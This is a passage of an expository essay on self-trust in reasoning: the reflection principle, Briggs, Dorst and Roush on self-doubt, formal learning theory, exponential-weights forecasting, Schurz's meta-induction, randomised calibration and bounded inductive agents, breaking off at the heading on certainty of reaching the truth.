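Other Dutch books concern how credences behave over the long run. If an agent's credence swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her at $0.30, sell it back at $0.70, and repeat. Demski concludes that a rational agent's credences must eventually settle. This argument is weaker than the one about the manuscript, since the bookmaker may be left with a worthless ticket if the next swing never comes. Bayesian updating alone does not guarantee that credences settle, as an example with a fair coin shows.

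### The reflection principle

Conservation of expected evidence constrains only the average of a reasoner's possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the scholar lowers her present credence to 0.6 and still expects to end up at 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. She now satisfies the principle, but she could still think the manuscript is 80 percent likely to be genuine if she ends up at 0.4 and only 40 percent likely if she ends up at 0.8. Both averages are 0.6, even though she treats a higher future credence as evidence that the manuscript is not genuine.

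The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, excludes this. It requires one's present credence in a claim, conditional on one's future credence in it being *y*, to equal *y*. In symbols, P₀(A given P₁(A) = *y*) = *y*, where P₀ stands for present credences and P₁ for future ones. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) infers from this that a gambler's present credence should be a mixture of the credences she might come to have. The principle therefore implies conservation of expected evidence, but is not implied by it.

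Van Fraassen's argument was a Dutch book. We can adapt the sailor's Dutch book by replacing the falling barometer with her own future credence. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that her credence in a storm will be 0.6 tomorrow morning, and credence 0.8 in a storm given that it is. She then loses $0.10 on the same three transactions whatever happens.

Even so, the principle seems wrong in many cases. In the best-known example, which Briggs takes from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you become certain that you are about to take it, the reflection principle requires you to already have credence 0.99 that you will be able to fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and know that you will later forget what you ate. You will remember only that you have spaghetti at 10 percent of your dinners,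 so your future credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. You should not lower your credence to 0.1 now, while you can see the spaghetti.

Forgetting matters because it leaves the future self with less information than the present one. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* derives a general version of the reflection principle for agents who always know what time it is and never forget anything. On this version, one's present credence must lie within the range of one's possible later credences. The derivation does not cover the spaghetti eater, who forgets.

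### Briggs's repair

Briggs says that an agent must obey the reflection principle if she is certain that she will update in the Bayesian way and that the evidence she updates on will be true. This qualified principle follows from the laws of probability, given some idealizing assumptions, such as that the agent knows her present credences perfectly. The condition fails for LSQ, which makes people either believe more than their evidence supports or believe false evidence.

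Hardly anyone can be certain of these things, so Briggs adds a formula for agents who are not. Given that her future credence will be *y*, an agent's present credence should be *y* minus the amount by which she expects *y* to exceed what true evidence would support. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You also know that he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly, so the probability of heads is 0.95. Your future credence of 1 will be too high by 0.05, so your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95. With LSQ, the correction removes the drug's whole effect, so learning that you will believe you can fly does not change your present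 credence that you can.

As Briggs acknowledges, the formula is true simply by the laws of probability, and it is useful, like Bayes's theorem, because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier ones. It is not a method for finding out how far to trust oneself, because to use it you must already know, for example, how often Persi guesses.

The Dutch book still needs an explanation, because one can be made against anyone who violates the original principle, including someone who sensibly refuses to believe that LSQ will enable her to fly. If her credence in flying is now 0.01, a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on it from her for $0.01 and sell it back to her for $0.99 once the drug has raised her credence to 0.99. Briggs argues that such a book reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. An incoherent agent accepts bets that would lose in every possible situation, while a self-doubting agent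 accepts bets that lose in every situation where she has her actual beliefs but would win in some situations where her beliefs were different. She suspects that her future credences will not fit her present ones, which is reasonable if someone is about to drug her.

Christensen concluded from his example that diachronic Dutch books prove nothing, since a conflict between someone's beliefs today and tomorrow is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences over time if her earlier and later beliefs fitted together no better than the beliefs of two strangers. Briggs therefore accepts the Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating, since it doesn't involve beliefs about one's own beliefs.

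Briggs's conflict with Jeffrey is narrower than it seems. Briggs holds that agents shouldn't adopt policies that lead to changes of belief they can't now support, and Jeffrey also held that an agent with a known policy must follow the Bayesian rule. They disagree about whether a good change of mind can come from outside such a policy. On Briggs's account, an agent is fully bound to trust her future self only if she will update as a Bayesian, whereas a radical probabilist can also trust the results of thinking that she can't yet describe.

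### Reasoners unsure whether they are rational

Even without drugs or forgetfulness, a careful person may doubt that her credences are right. Dorst, in *Evidence*, calls a reasoner modest if she is uncertain which credences her evidence warrants, and he thinks evidence often requires modesty. Suppose you and a colleague look at the same two spoons, and you are confident that the top one is longer but she is not. If you were certain that your shared evidence warranted confidence, you could dismiss her opinion as a mistake. But you should take her opinion seriously, so you should not be certain that the evidence warrants confidence.

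Dorst asks how a modest reasoner should defer to her evidence when she doesn't know what it warrants. Under an analogue of the reflection principle, her credence in a claim, given that the rational credence in it is *y*, should be *y*. Dorst shows that this fails for modest reasoners. Suppose either you or Imani has the rational credences. Imani is certain that she has them, and you think it equally likely to be either of you. If the rational credence in "Imani has the rational credences" is 0.5, then you must be the rational one, because only you have that credence, and the claim is false. Given that the rational credence is 0.5, your own credence should therefore be 0, but the analogue requires it to be 0.5. Dorst proves that the analogue always requires a reasoner to be certain that the rational credences include certainty that they are the rational ones.

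He proposes a weaker principle called Trust. If you learn that your evidence warrants a credence of at least *t* in a claim, your credence should be at least *t*. The same must hold after you take any further information into account. In Imani's case, learning that the rational credence is at least 0.5 excludes neither of you, so you stay at 0.5, which satisfies Trust. Learning that it is at least 0.7 shows that Imani is the rational one, so you move to 1, which also satisfies Trust.

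Trust is attractive partly because it rules out having a credence of at least *t* in "this is true, but my evidence warrants less than *t*". It also connects a person's opinions about the evidence to her opinions about the world. For example, if she should be at least 90 percent confident that she should be at least 90 percent confident of something, she should be at least 81 percent confident of it, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

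It also rules out evidence that reliably misleads. Dorst imagines Sybil and Phan, who know that one of them has the rational credences. Each is 90 percent confident that the other one does. Whichever of them is rational, the rational opinion is therefore that the other probably is, which is wrong, and they both know this. If someone offers them even-money bets on which of them is rational, betting according to the rational credences is certain to lose, whereas refusing to bet costs nothing.

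It seems that a person should always expect to do at least as well by using free evidence as by ignoring it. Dorst proves that evidence has this value only if Trust holds, and that Trust is also sufficient in a wide class of models. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) builds on this result and treats deferring to someone as preferring, for every decision, to use that person's opinions rather than one's own.

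Dorst admits that Trust has a drawback. It implies that if you should be certain of something, you should be certain that you should be. This resembles the KK principle, with warranted certainty in place of knowledge, and philosophers who accept Williamson's argument about the distant tree have reason to be suspicious of it. Dorst answers that weaker principles allow cases like Sybil and Phan's. So his reasoners may doubt themselves, but they can't be completely ignorant of what their evidence makes certain.

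Dorst extends Trust to any body of evidence that includes all of one's present evidence. This covers a future self who has learned new facts and forgotten nothing, if she responds rationally to her evidence. Trust concerns the credences that the later evidence warrants, so the credences that the drug produces in LSQ are not a counterexample. For the same reason, Trust doesn't determine how far one should trust the credences one will actually have.

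### Correcting for one's own track record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should probably become less confident, but it is hard to explain why in terms of her credences. Suppose she has a credence above 0.99 in the diagnosis and knows this perfectly. She can't coherently also have a credence above 0.05 that she is this confident and wrong. Since she is certain that she is this confident, that would mean a credence above 0.05 that the diagnosis is wrong, and so a credence below 0.95 that it is right. A coherent person who knows her own credences apparently can't doubt her judgment, even slightly.

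The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush avoids this result by comparing the doctor's credence with an objective probability instead of with the doctor's other credences. A person's calibration curve gives the objective probability that a claim is true for each level of confidence she might have in it. The laws of probability alone don't force credences to match objective probabilities, so the doctor can coherently believe that she is 99 percent confident and that diagnoses she makes with that much confidence are right much less often, as long as she is not completely certain of both. This conflict then gives her a reason to change her credence.

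Roush bases the change in credence on the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that one's credence should match what one takes the objective probability to be. Suppose an eyewitness is 90 percent confident that the third man in a line-up is the murderer, and learns that witnesses like her who are 90 percent confident are right 70 percent of the time. Under the rule, she should lower her confidence to 70 percent. If she isn't sure the finding applies to her, and thinks her true rate is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent, she should settle on 80 percent. She shouldn't then use the same statistics to correct that 80 percent, because they describe witnesses' confidence before any correction.

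This kind of self-correction requires only limited self-knowledge. The witness must know how confident she is, and she needs evidence about how often such confidence is justified. She doesn't need to know how her memory works, or whether her errors come from misreading her evidence or missing some of it.

A rule of this kind may give too little weight to whether someone has reasoned correctly. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz imagine that Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and that only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 percent of the time. If each adopts that figure as their credence in their own conclusion, Anton has credence 0.6 in the conclusion the evidence supports, Ana has 0.6 in its opposite, and both comply with the rule. Sliwa and Horowitz would instead require both to have credence 0.6 in the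 conclusion the evidence supports. As the encyclopedia points out, Ana can't follow that advice, because she has misjudged which conclusion that is. An externalist may accept a standard that Ana can't apply, but it won't help her correct her mistake.

### Which process is one's own

All these principles need a way to tell which future credences deserve trust. The commenter argues that radical probabilism doesn't provide one. An agent trusts a sequence of credences, but the theory doesn't specify where the sequence comes from, so it allows a distinction between changing credences by thinking and by taking a pill but doesn't explain it. Replying that the trusted process differs from whatever happens in the agent's brain isn't enough, because we then need an account of how the two are related. Without that account, we can't tell which future credences belong to the process, so we can't check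 it for Dutch books.

Demski agrees that people are often in this position. They expect to reach better conclusions by doing philosophy, but they can't specify their own thinking exactly, so they can't say precisely what would continue it and what would disrupt it. People also learn by reading and by talking to others, and some books and friends are bad for their judgment, so it doesn't help to say that good thinking comes from within.

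In an example from Briggs, how much weight you should give a future belief depends on how you expect to acquire it. You are agnostic about God and are considering a doctoral programme at the fictional William James University, where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe. You think it 90 percent likely that studying there would make you a theist. If you regard the programme as a corruption of your standards, your future theism is no evidence that God exists. If you regard it as training in noticing evidence you now miss, you should give your future opinion its full weight today. Briggs's principles determine how much weight to give that opinion only after you have decided which description is right, or how probable each is. Briggs also excludes an education that gives you good reason to question Bayesian updating, though a radical probabilist could count such an education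 as progress.

Demski thinks logical induction fully answers the commenter's objection. A logical inductor's future credences are the later outputs of a mathematically defined procedure, and the inductor comes to trust those outputs in the sense of a slightly weakened reflection principle. The commenter still doubts that the inductor knows the procedure is its own.

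## Formal learners that succeed without a model of themselves

A logical inductor is a hard case because it has beliefs about its own beliefs. Simpler learners don't, but mathematicians have proved that some of them succeed on every sequence of data within a stated range, and that others have a guarantee that holds on any data.

### Converging on the truth

Formal learning theory studies which questions a method can answer reliably as evidence accumulates. It goes back to work in the 1960s by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and by E. Mark Gold. Gold was modelling how a child learns a language (Feldbacher-Escamilla 2019, *Epistemic Engineering*). Kevin Kelly is perhaps the theory's most prominent recent defender.

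A learning problem consists of rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and all the infinite sequences of observations that the background assumptions allow. A method outputs a hypothesis after each observation. It converges in the limit if its output eventually stops changing, and it solves the problem if it converges to the true hypothesis on every allowed sequence. Deciding with certainty is harder, because the method must at some point mark an output as final, and that output must be correct.

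Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, described a machine that answers yes or no and may change its answer any finite number of times, as long as its last answer is correct. No algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. But a machine of Putnam's kind can print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if it stops. This machine changes its answer at most once and always ends with the right one. While its latest answer is "no", nobody has a general way to tell whether it will change to "yes". Putnam noted that even when such a procedure has reached the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

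The encyclopedia article *Formal Learning Theory* illustrates the same point with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all are black. A bold method outputs "all ravens are black" after the first black raven and keeps that answer unless a raven of another colour turns up, when it switches for good to "not all ravens are black". The method is right from the start if every raven the ornithologist will ever see is black, and otherwise from the first exception onwards, so it solves the problem with at most one change of mind.

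The ornithologist knows the question is settled if she finds a raven that isn't black, but if all ravens are black, she never knows. Suppose a bell were meant to ring once her method had reached its final, correct answer, and it rang after a thousand black ravens. The next raven could still be white, and the bell would have rung anyway, because its ringing could depend only on the first thousand. A bell that never rings falsely must therefore stay silent for as long as the ravens are black. The article quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

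Anyone who follows the proof can know that the bold method will end up right, and so can endorse it without knowing whether its current answer is correct. The method itself includes no assessment of its own reliability and needs to record only whether it has seen an exception.

A sceptical method that never goes beyond the evidence does worse. It never makes a mistake, but if all the ravens are black it never answers the question. A method that outputs "all ravens are black" regardless of the evidence is right on just one sequence. Kelly compares this kind of fixed bias to a stopped watch, which may show the right time when someone looks at it but is not a reliable way to tell the time.

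The theory also gives a reason to prefer the bold method to a counter-inductive one, which predicts a non-black raven as long as all the ravens so far have been black. If the counter-inductive method never stops predicting this, it fails when every raven is black. If it stops after a thousand black ravens, the next one may be white, and it has to change its answer a second time. This argument does not rely on induction's past successes, so it avoids the circularity of using each method to justify itself. But it matters only to someone who wants to reach the truth with few changes of answer, because a method can give any answers for the first million ravens and still converge to the truth.

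### Problems that no method can solve

Background assumptions heavily affect what a method can achieve. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample contradicts either hypothesis, because the swans seen so far could all be exceptions. She can still solve the problem by keeping her current answer until more than 70 percent of the swans seen so far are the other colour, and then switching. As she sees more swans, the fraction that are the true majority colour approaches 100 percent, so she eventually settles on the right answer. The method requires storing the current answer, but not having any beliefs about it.

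Without that assumption, swans of both colours may keep turning up for ever, and no method can solve the problem of whether infinitely many swans are black. Given any method, we can construct a sequence on which it fails by making the next swan black whenever the method outputs "finitely many" and white whenever it outputs "infinitely many". If the method never settles on an answer, it fails. If it settles on "finitely many", black swans keep coming and it is wrong. If it settles on "infinitely many", every swan from then on is white, so only finitely many are black and it is wrong again.

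A general theorem separates the two cases. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will show that it is false. "At most three swans are black" is refutable, since a fourth black swan would disprove it. A method can solve a problem exactly when each hypothesis is equivalent to a list, possibly infinite, of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition, because it means that at most one swan is black, or at most two, or at most three, and so on. "Infinitely many swans are black" does not meet it when both colours may keep appearing forever.

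The theorem applies to every method, including those that contain a complete description of their own code, so adding such a description would not help a method with the second swan problem.

### Learning from experts

Forecasters often cannot assume that any of their hypotheses is true. In the theory of prediction with expert advice, a forecaster combines the forecasts of several experts, who may be people, instruments or programs, and tries to do almost as well as the best of them. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues analysed this task without assuming anything about how the data arise. The weather, for example, could follow a fixed frequency, change its pattern every week or be chosen by an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail.

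The best-known method is the exponential-weights rule:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Each evening, forecast the average of the experts' forecasts, counting each in proportion to its weight.
3. The next day, work out each expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad its forecast was.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η determines how quickly the rule reacts.

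Suppose one expert gives rain a probability of 90 percent and another gives it 20 percent. With equal weights, the rule forecasts 55 percent. If it rains and the loss is the squared error, the first expert loses 0.01 and the second 0.64. With η set to 1 to make the effect easy to see, the first expert now has about 65 percent of the total weight. If both experts repeat their forecasts, the rule's next forecast is about 66 percent.

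The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight. For *N* experts and *T* rounds, the regret is at most √((*T*/2) ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. *MetaCURL* (2024) states this result for losses that lie between 0 and 1 and are convex, meaning the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 a round. With a million experts, it rises only to about 263, or 0.026 a round.

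The proof compares two facts about the sum of the weights. The sum starts at *N* and can never fall below the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−η*L*) if that expert's total loss is *L*. But whenever the forecaster does badly, the experts must have done badly on average, so the sum must shrink. In each round it shrinks to at most e^(−η × the forecaster's loss + η²/8) times its previous size. If the forecaster's total loss is *F*, putting these facts together gives

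e^(−η*L*) ≤ *N* × e^(−η*F* + η²*T*/8), and so *F* − *L* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the rule is slow to favor the better experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the rule responds too strongly to single days. The best choice, η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), makes the two terms equal. In the example with 10 experts, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 53.6.

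This choice requires knowing *T* in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) shows that a forecaster who doesn't know *T* can lower the learning rate over time and keep the regret below √(*T* ln *N*), which is about 152 in the example.

A small regret is worth little if all the experts are bad. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and nine experts each forecast the same chance of rain every day, ranging from 10 percent to 90 percent in steps of 10. The best of them, who always says 50 percent, loses 0.25 a day, and the rule can do no better than roughly that. If we add a tenth expert who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the opposite of today's, the rule's total loss over 10,000 days is at most about 108, even if that expert is wrong on the first day. The rule improves by relying on an expert whose forecasts already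 fit the pattern, without discovering the pattern itself.

The rule stores only the experts' weights, not its own forecasts, and it does not use its own loss to update the weights. The programmer could use the entries in the rain program's catalogue as experts, including entry 17, and the rule would then learn which entries forecast well. The rule that combines the entries need not be one of them. If it isn't, the program would have no information about how it combines the entries, but the bound would still hold.

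### Schurz's justification of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used such results to answer Hume's problem of induction. He follows Hans Reichenbach, who proposed in the 1930s that we justify induction by comparing it with the alternatives rather than by showing that it will succeed. Reichenbach considered only series of events in which frequencies settle at a limit. Feldbacher-Escamilla identifies two weaknesses in Reichenbach's argument. Infinitely many rival methods also find the limit, so the argument seems to justify all of them. It also does not cover series without a limit, which people can sometimes predict.

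Schurz avoids the assumption about limits by applying induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events. This is called meta-induction, and exponential weights is one way to do it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is a mathematical theorem that meta-induction predicts, in the long run, about as well as the best available method, whatever the world is like.
2. So people who want to predict well have a reason to use meta-induction, even if they have no idea whether the future will resemble the past.
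3. Up to now, inductive methods have predicted better than their rivals.
4. Meta-induction therefore recommends relying on inductive methods now.

The third step appeals to induction's track record, as Van Cleve and Papineau did. In their arguments, the record could support a conclusion only if induction was already reliable. Schurz instead uses the theorem to justify following the record, and its proof assumes nothing about the future.

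Critics may suspect that the argument would justify counter-induction just as well. Feldbacher-Escamilla, who defends Schurz's approach, answers that the objection's assumptions are self-defeating. The simplest version of the objection fails more directly, because a counter-inductive rule, which raises the weight of experts with large losses, can do much worse than the best expert. If one expert always predicts rain, another always predicts dry weather, and it rains every day, the rule soon relies almost entirely on the second expert and loses nearly 1 a day, while the first loses nothing. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of days. The inductive and counter-inductive forecasters rated themselves equally, but only the inductive rule has the guarantee.

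A version of the objection that is harder to answer changes how we measure success. Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Someone could likewise score forecasts by their error before some date and by one minus their error afterwards. If error means the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the exponential-weights bound holds for this score too. After the date, the rule would gradually move towards the experts everybody else considers the worst. Schurz's argument therefore also needs a reason to measure success in the ordinary way.

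Even with the ordinary score, the argument shows only that someone who uses meta-induction will not do much worse in the long run than anyone using one of the available methods. It doesn't establish that tomorrow's forecast will be good. This guarantee is weaker than what Hume's sceptic demanded, as Feldbacher-Escamilla accepts when he proposes replacing absolute justification with relative justification.

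### Why a calibrated forecaster needs chance

Calibration compares a forecaster's predictions with what happens, not with its experts' performance as regret does. Dawid's rain rule is calibrated in any climate where the frequency of rain approaches a fixed value. But no deterministic rule, meaning one whose forecasts depend only on the past, can be strictly calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits the argument for this to Oakes.

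*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) measures calibration with a score. Suppose a forecaster may announce only a 5 percent chance of rain, 15 percent, and so on up to 95 percent. The calibration score is the average distance between each of these ten forecasts and the share of wet days among the days the forecaster used it, weighted by how often the forecaster used it. A score of zero is perfect.

Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. It then rains whenever the forecaster says 45 percent or less and stays dry whenever she says 55 percent or more, so the distance is at least 55 percentage points in both cases. Her score therefore never falls below 0.55. Because she is deterministic, anyone with her rule could work out the whole sequence beforehand, so the weather doesn't need to react to her forecasts.

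If we apply the construction to the rain program, it prints 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Each forecast of 1/2 makes the day dry and each lower forecast makes it wet, so dry and wet days alternate for ever. As before, the program seems calibrated if we pool all the forecasts close to 50 percent, but not if we separate the forecasts of exactly 1/2 from those just below it. Tests that blur such sharp boundaries are easier to pass. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), some deterministic forecasters satisfy weaker notions, called weak and smooth calibration, on every sequence.

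Self-knowledge would not help the forecaster pass the strict test. Suppose she knows her own rule perfectly and knows that it will rain exactly when her forecast is below one half. Any forecast below one half makes rain certain, and any other forecast makes dry weather certain. No forecast she could announce would be accurate, even though she can predict in detail how each would fail.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does if she chooses each forecast partly at random. The weather may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on that day's random choice. Hart reports that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true. It appeared in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

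Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather:

1. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast.
2. With *k* evenly spaced forecasts, rounding adds at most 1/(2*k*) to her score. After *k*³ days, chance variation adds at most another 1/(2*k*) on average.
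3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, some strategy of the forecaster keeps the expected score at or below 1/*k*.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which players may randomise. It implies that a single strategy of the forecaster achieves this score against every strategy of the rainmaker.

With ten permitted forecasts, a thousand days are enough to reduce the expected score to 0.1. The proof shows that the strategy exists without constructing it, but other mathematicians have found explicit procedures. In Foster's procedure, the forecaster randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts. If she tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 45 and 55 percent, the rainmaker cannot make rain follow one and dry weather the other. If he makes most days wet instead, she sees this in the record and raises her forecasts.

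A procedure that randomises afresh each evening takes the past weather and its own past forecasts as inputs. It therefore uses the log that the rain program originally lacked. It uses the log as data and does not need a description of how it produced the entries.

Foster and Vohra's result also makes calibration weaker evidence of understanding, since a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

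### Learners that act

All these learners only make predictions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that also has to choose. In each round it picks one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory leaves those rewards undefined.

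The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A bounded rational inductive agent must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by choosing what it recommends, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

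The agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that promises a lot only if it has good evidence that the promises are false. Suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount that varies from round to round. If the agent cannot compute or predict such digits, it should bet on π when the known amount is below 0.5 and take the known amount when it is higher. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. This amount is always paid, so the agent's estimates must almost always be at least as high. Other hypotheses recommend π and promise slightly less than 0.5. Betting on π pays more than that on average, so the estimates must also approach at least 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn these amounts, which it can do only by choosing correctly in nearly every round.

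Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit over time, so a poor hypothesis can always bid again.

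The theory also covers a problem in which the agent's choice affects the value of an option. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that knew both rewards would therefore know its own choice in advance. Whichever option it was going to choose, the other would give a higher reward. So no deterministic agent can know both rewards and always choose the better option.

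The bounded agent avoids the contradiction because it does not have to predict its own choice. Following the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always yields 0.5, so the agent must come to estimate a reward of at least 0.5 and actually receive that much, which means taking the first option in nearly every round. Its regret is high, since the second option would supposedly have yielded 1 each time. An agent with access to independent random numbers could keep its regret low, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomising. They also point out that minimising regret can mean getting lower actual rewards.

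The agent's estimates are a modest form of self-assessment, because they are about the results of its own choices. In the long run they are not too optimistic on average, even though the agent needs no account of how it chooses. The agent is like the chicken-sexer who knows how often she is right but not how she tells the chicks apart.

The agent's own method cannot be among the hypotheses it tests, at least if those hypotheses include everything computable within a certain time limit. Suppose the agent ran within that limit. Some hypothesis within the limit could compute the agent's choice in every round, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis and would have no grounds for rejecting it. The agent must therefore take longer to compute than the hypotheses it tests, though the auction needs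 only slightly more time. The proof assumes that in infinitely many rounds the agent has more than one option and estimates its reward at less than 1.

### What the guarantees are relative to

Every guarantee holds relative to something that the learner does not choose for itself.

| Learner | What it achieves | Relative to | Information about itself that it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold raven method | Settles on the truth with at most one change of mind | The two hypotheses and the observations allowed | None |
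| Exponential weights | Total loss close to the best expert's | The experts and the way of scoring forecasts | None |
| Randomised forecaster | Small expected calibration score | The permitted forecasts, and weather that cannot depend on the day's random choice | Its past forecasts |
| Bounded inductive agent | In the long run, at least the reward that some easily identified option guarantees | The hypotheses it covers | Its estimates and the results of its tests |

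None of the four has to represent its method, identify a described method as its own or believe that its method is reliable. The last two keep records of their own outputs, which is at most a simple form of knowledge of their own beliefs. So reliability over these ranges does not require the more demanding kinds of self-knowledge.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that no machine learning algorithm learns well from every kind of data without an inductive bias, a built-in preference among hypotheses, so our reasons for trusting an algorithm's output are relative to its bias. This also applies to exponential weights, whose guarantee holds on any data only because it is relative to the experts' performance. The experts must supply whatever bias is needed to predict well.

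A program that ran exponential weights by accident would have had the same regret bound even before anyone proved it. This counts against the possible objection that these learners get their self-knowledge from the mathematicians who proved the theorems.

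## Bayesian learners that are certain of their own success

Unlike the exponential-weights rule, which has a guarantee but assigns no probability to its own success, a Bayesian learner can be certain that it will succeed without having a guarantee. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and conditionalizes on each new observation. The prior then gives probability 1 to the learner being calibrated and finding the truth in the long run, whether or not the prior suits the world.

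### Calibration by one's own prior

Dawid imagines a forecaster with a prior over every possible course of the weather. Each evening she announces her probability of rain tomorrow, given everything she has observed. A tester chooses which days to count, using any rule that settles the choice by the evening before, and compares the share of those days that were wet with her average forecast for them. Dawid proved that if the tester counts infinitely many days, the forecaster's prior gives probability 1 to the gap between the two figures shrinking to zero. Calibration at 30 percent is the special case in which the tester counts only the days with forecasts close to 30 percent.

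The proof uses the fact that, by her own credences, the expected error of each forecast is zero. If we count rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, a forecast of 30 percent is too low by 0.7 on a wet day and too high by 0.3 on a dry one, so the expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The errors on the selected days are therefore like winnings in a fair game. Dawid divides the error on the *n*th selected day by *n* and adds up the results. The expected square of this sum never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41, so by a standard theorem about fair games the sum converges with probability 1. Whenever it converges, the average error goes to zero.

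Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own, so her prior need not fit the climate. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, describes someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. Her credences are coherent, and she is certain that she is perfectly calibrated. Someone with the opposite opinion would be just as certain, but in most climates both would be wrong within days.

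A Bayesian will follow the rain program's rule and announce (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if she thinks that rain has the same unknown chance every day, independently of other days, and at first considers every value of that chance equally likely. Her prior gives probability 1 to passing the test that counts only days after a wet day, but both she and the program fail it if wet and dry days alternate. The program makes the same forecasts with no credence in its own success, so her certainty does not make her any more reliable.

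The theorem concerns the set of weather sequences on which forecasts calculated from her prior match the outcomes. She gives that set high probability, but she thereby endorses her own forecasts only if she also knows that these forecasts are hers.

### Evidence that a coherent forecaster must discount

Dawid concludes that a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility that she is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. Suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is as likely as not to exceed. After a thousand days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 800 times. An onlooker would expect her next figure to be too low as well. But she chose that figure knowing the whole record, and if she had thought it was probably too low, she would have named a higher one.

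She also can't use her past record to adjust a forecast once she has arrived at it. Suppose it rained on only 20 percent of the days when she forecast 30 percent, and she now arrives at 30 again. She has already taken that record into account, so announcing 20 percent instead would give one event two probabilities on the same information. The eyewitness who lowers her confidence after reading about other witnesses doesn't have this problem, because the statistics are new to her.

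Dawid found this hard to accept. He was attracted to a version of Cromwell's rule, which reserves probability zero for events one can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. Miscalibration can't be safely ignored, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated. When a computer system for medical diagnosis goes wrong, its users modify or replace it, and Dawid thought people should treat their own priors just as tentatively. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve their forecasts.

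A forecaster could avoid the conflict if her prior already made every correction that her record might warrant. Dawid doubted that such a "self-calibrating" prior could exist, and Oakes (1985) proved that none does.

Kadane saw less of a problem, because the theorem is about the infinitely distant future. No finite record contradicts it, since later days could always close the gap. A complete prior also specifies in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, so he asked why she should change anything when one of those records occurs. This defends her coherence, but her certainty is worth little to anyone else, because it would survive any record. Kadane thought nobody could produce such a prior, since it would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology.

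### Certainty of reaching the truth

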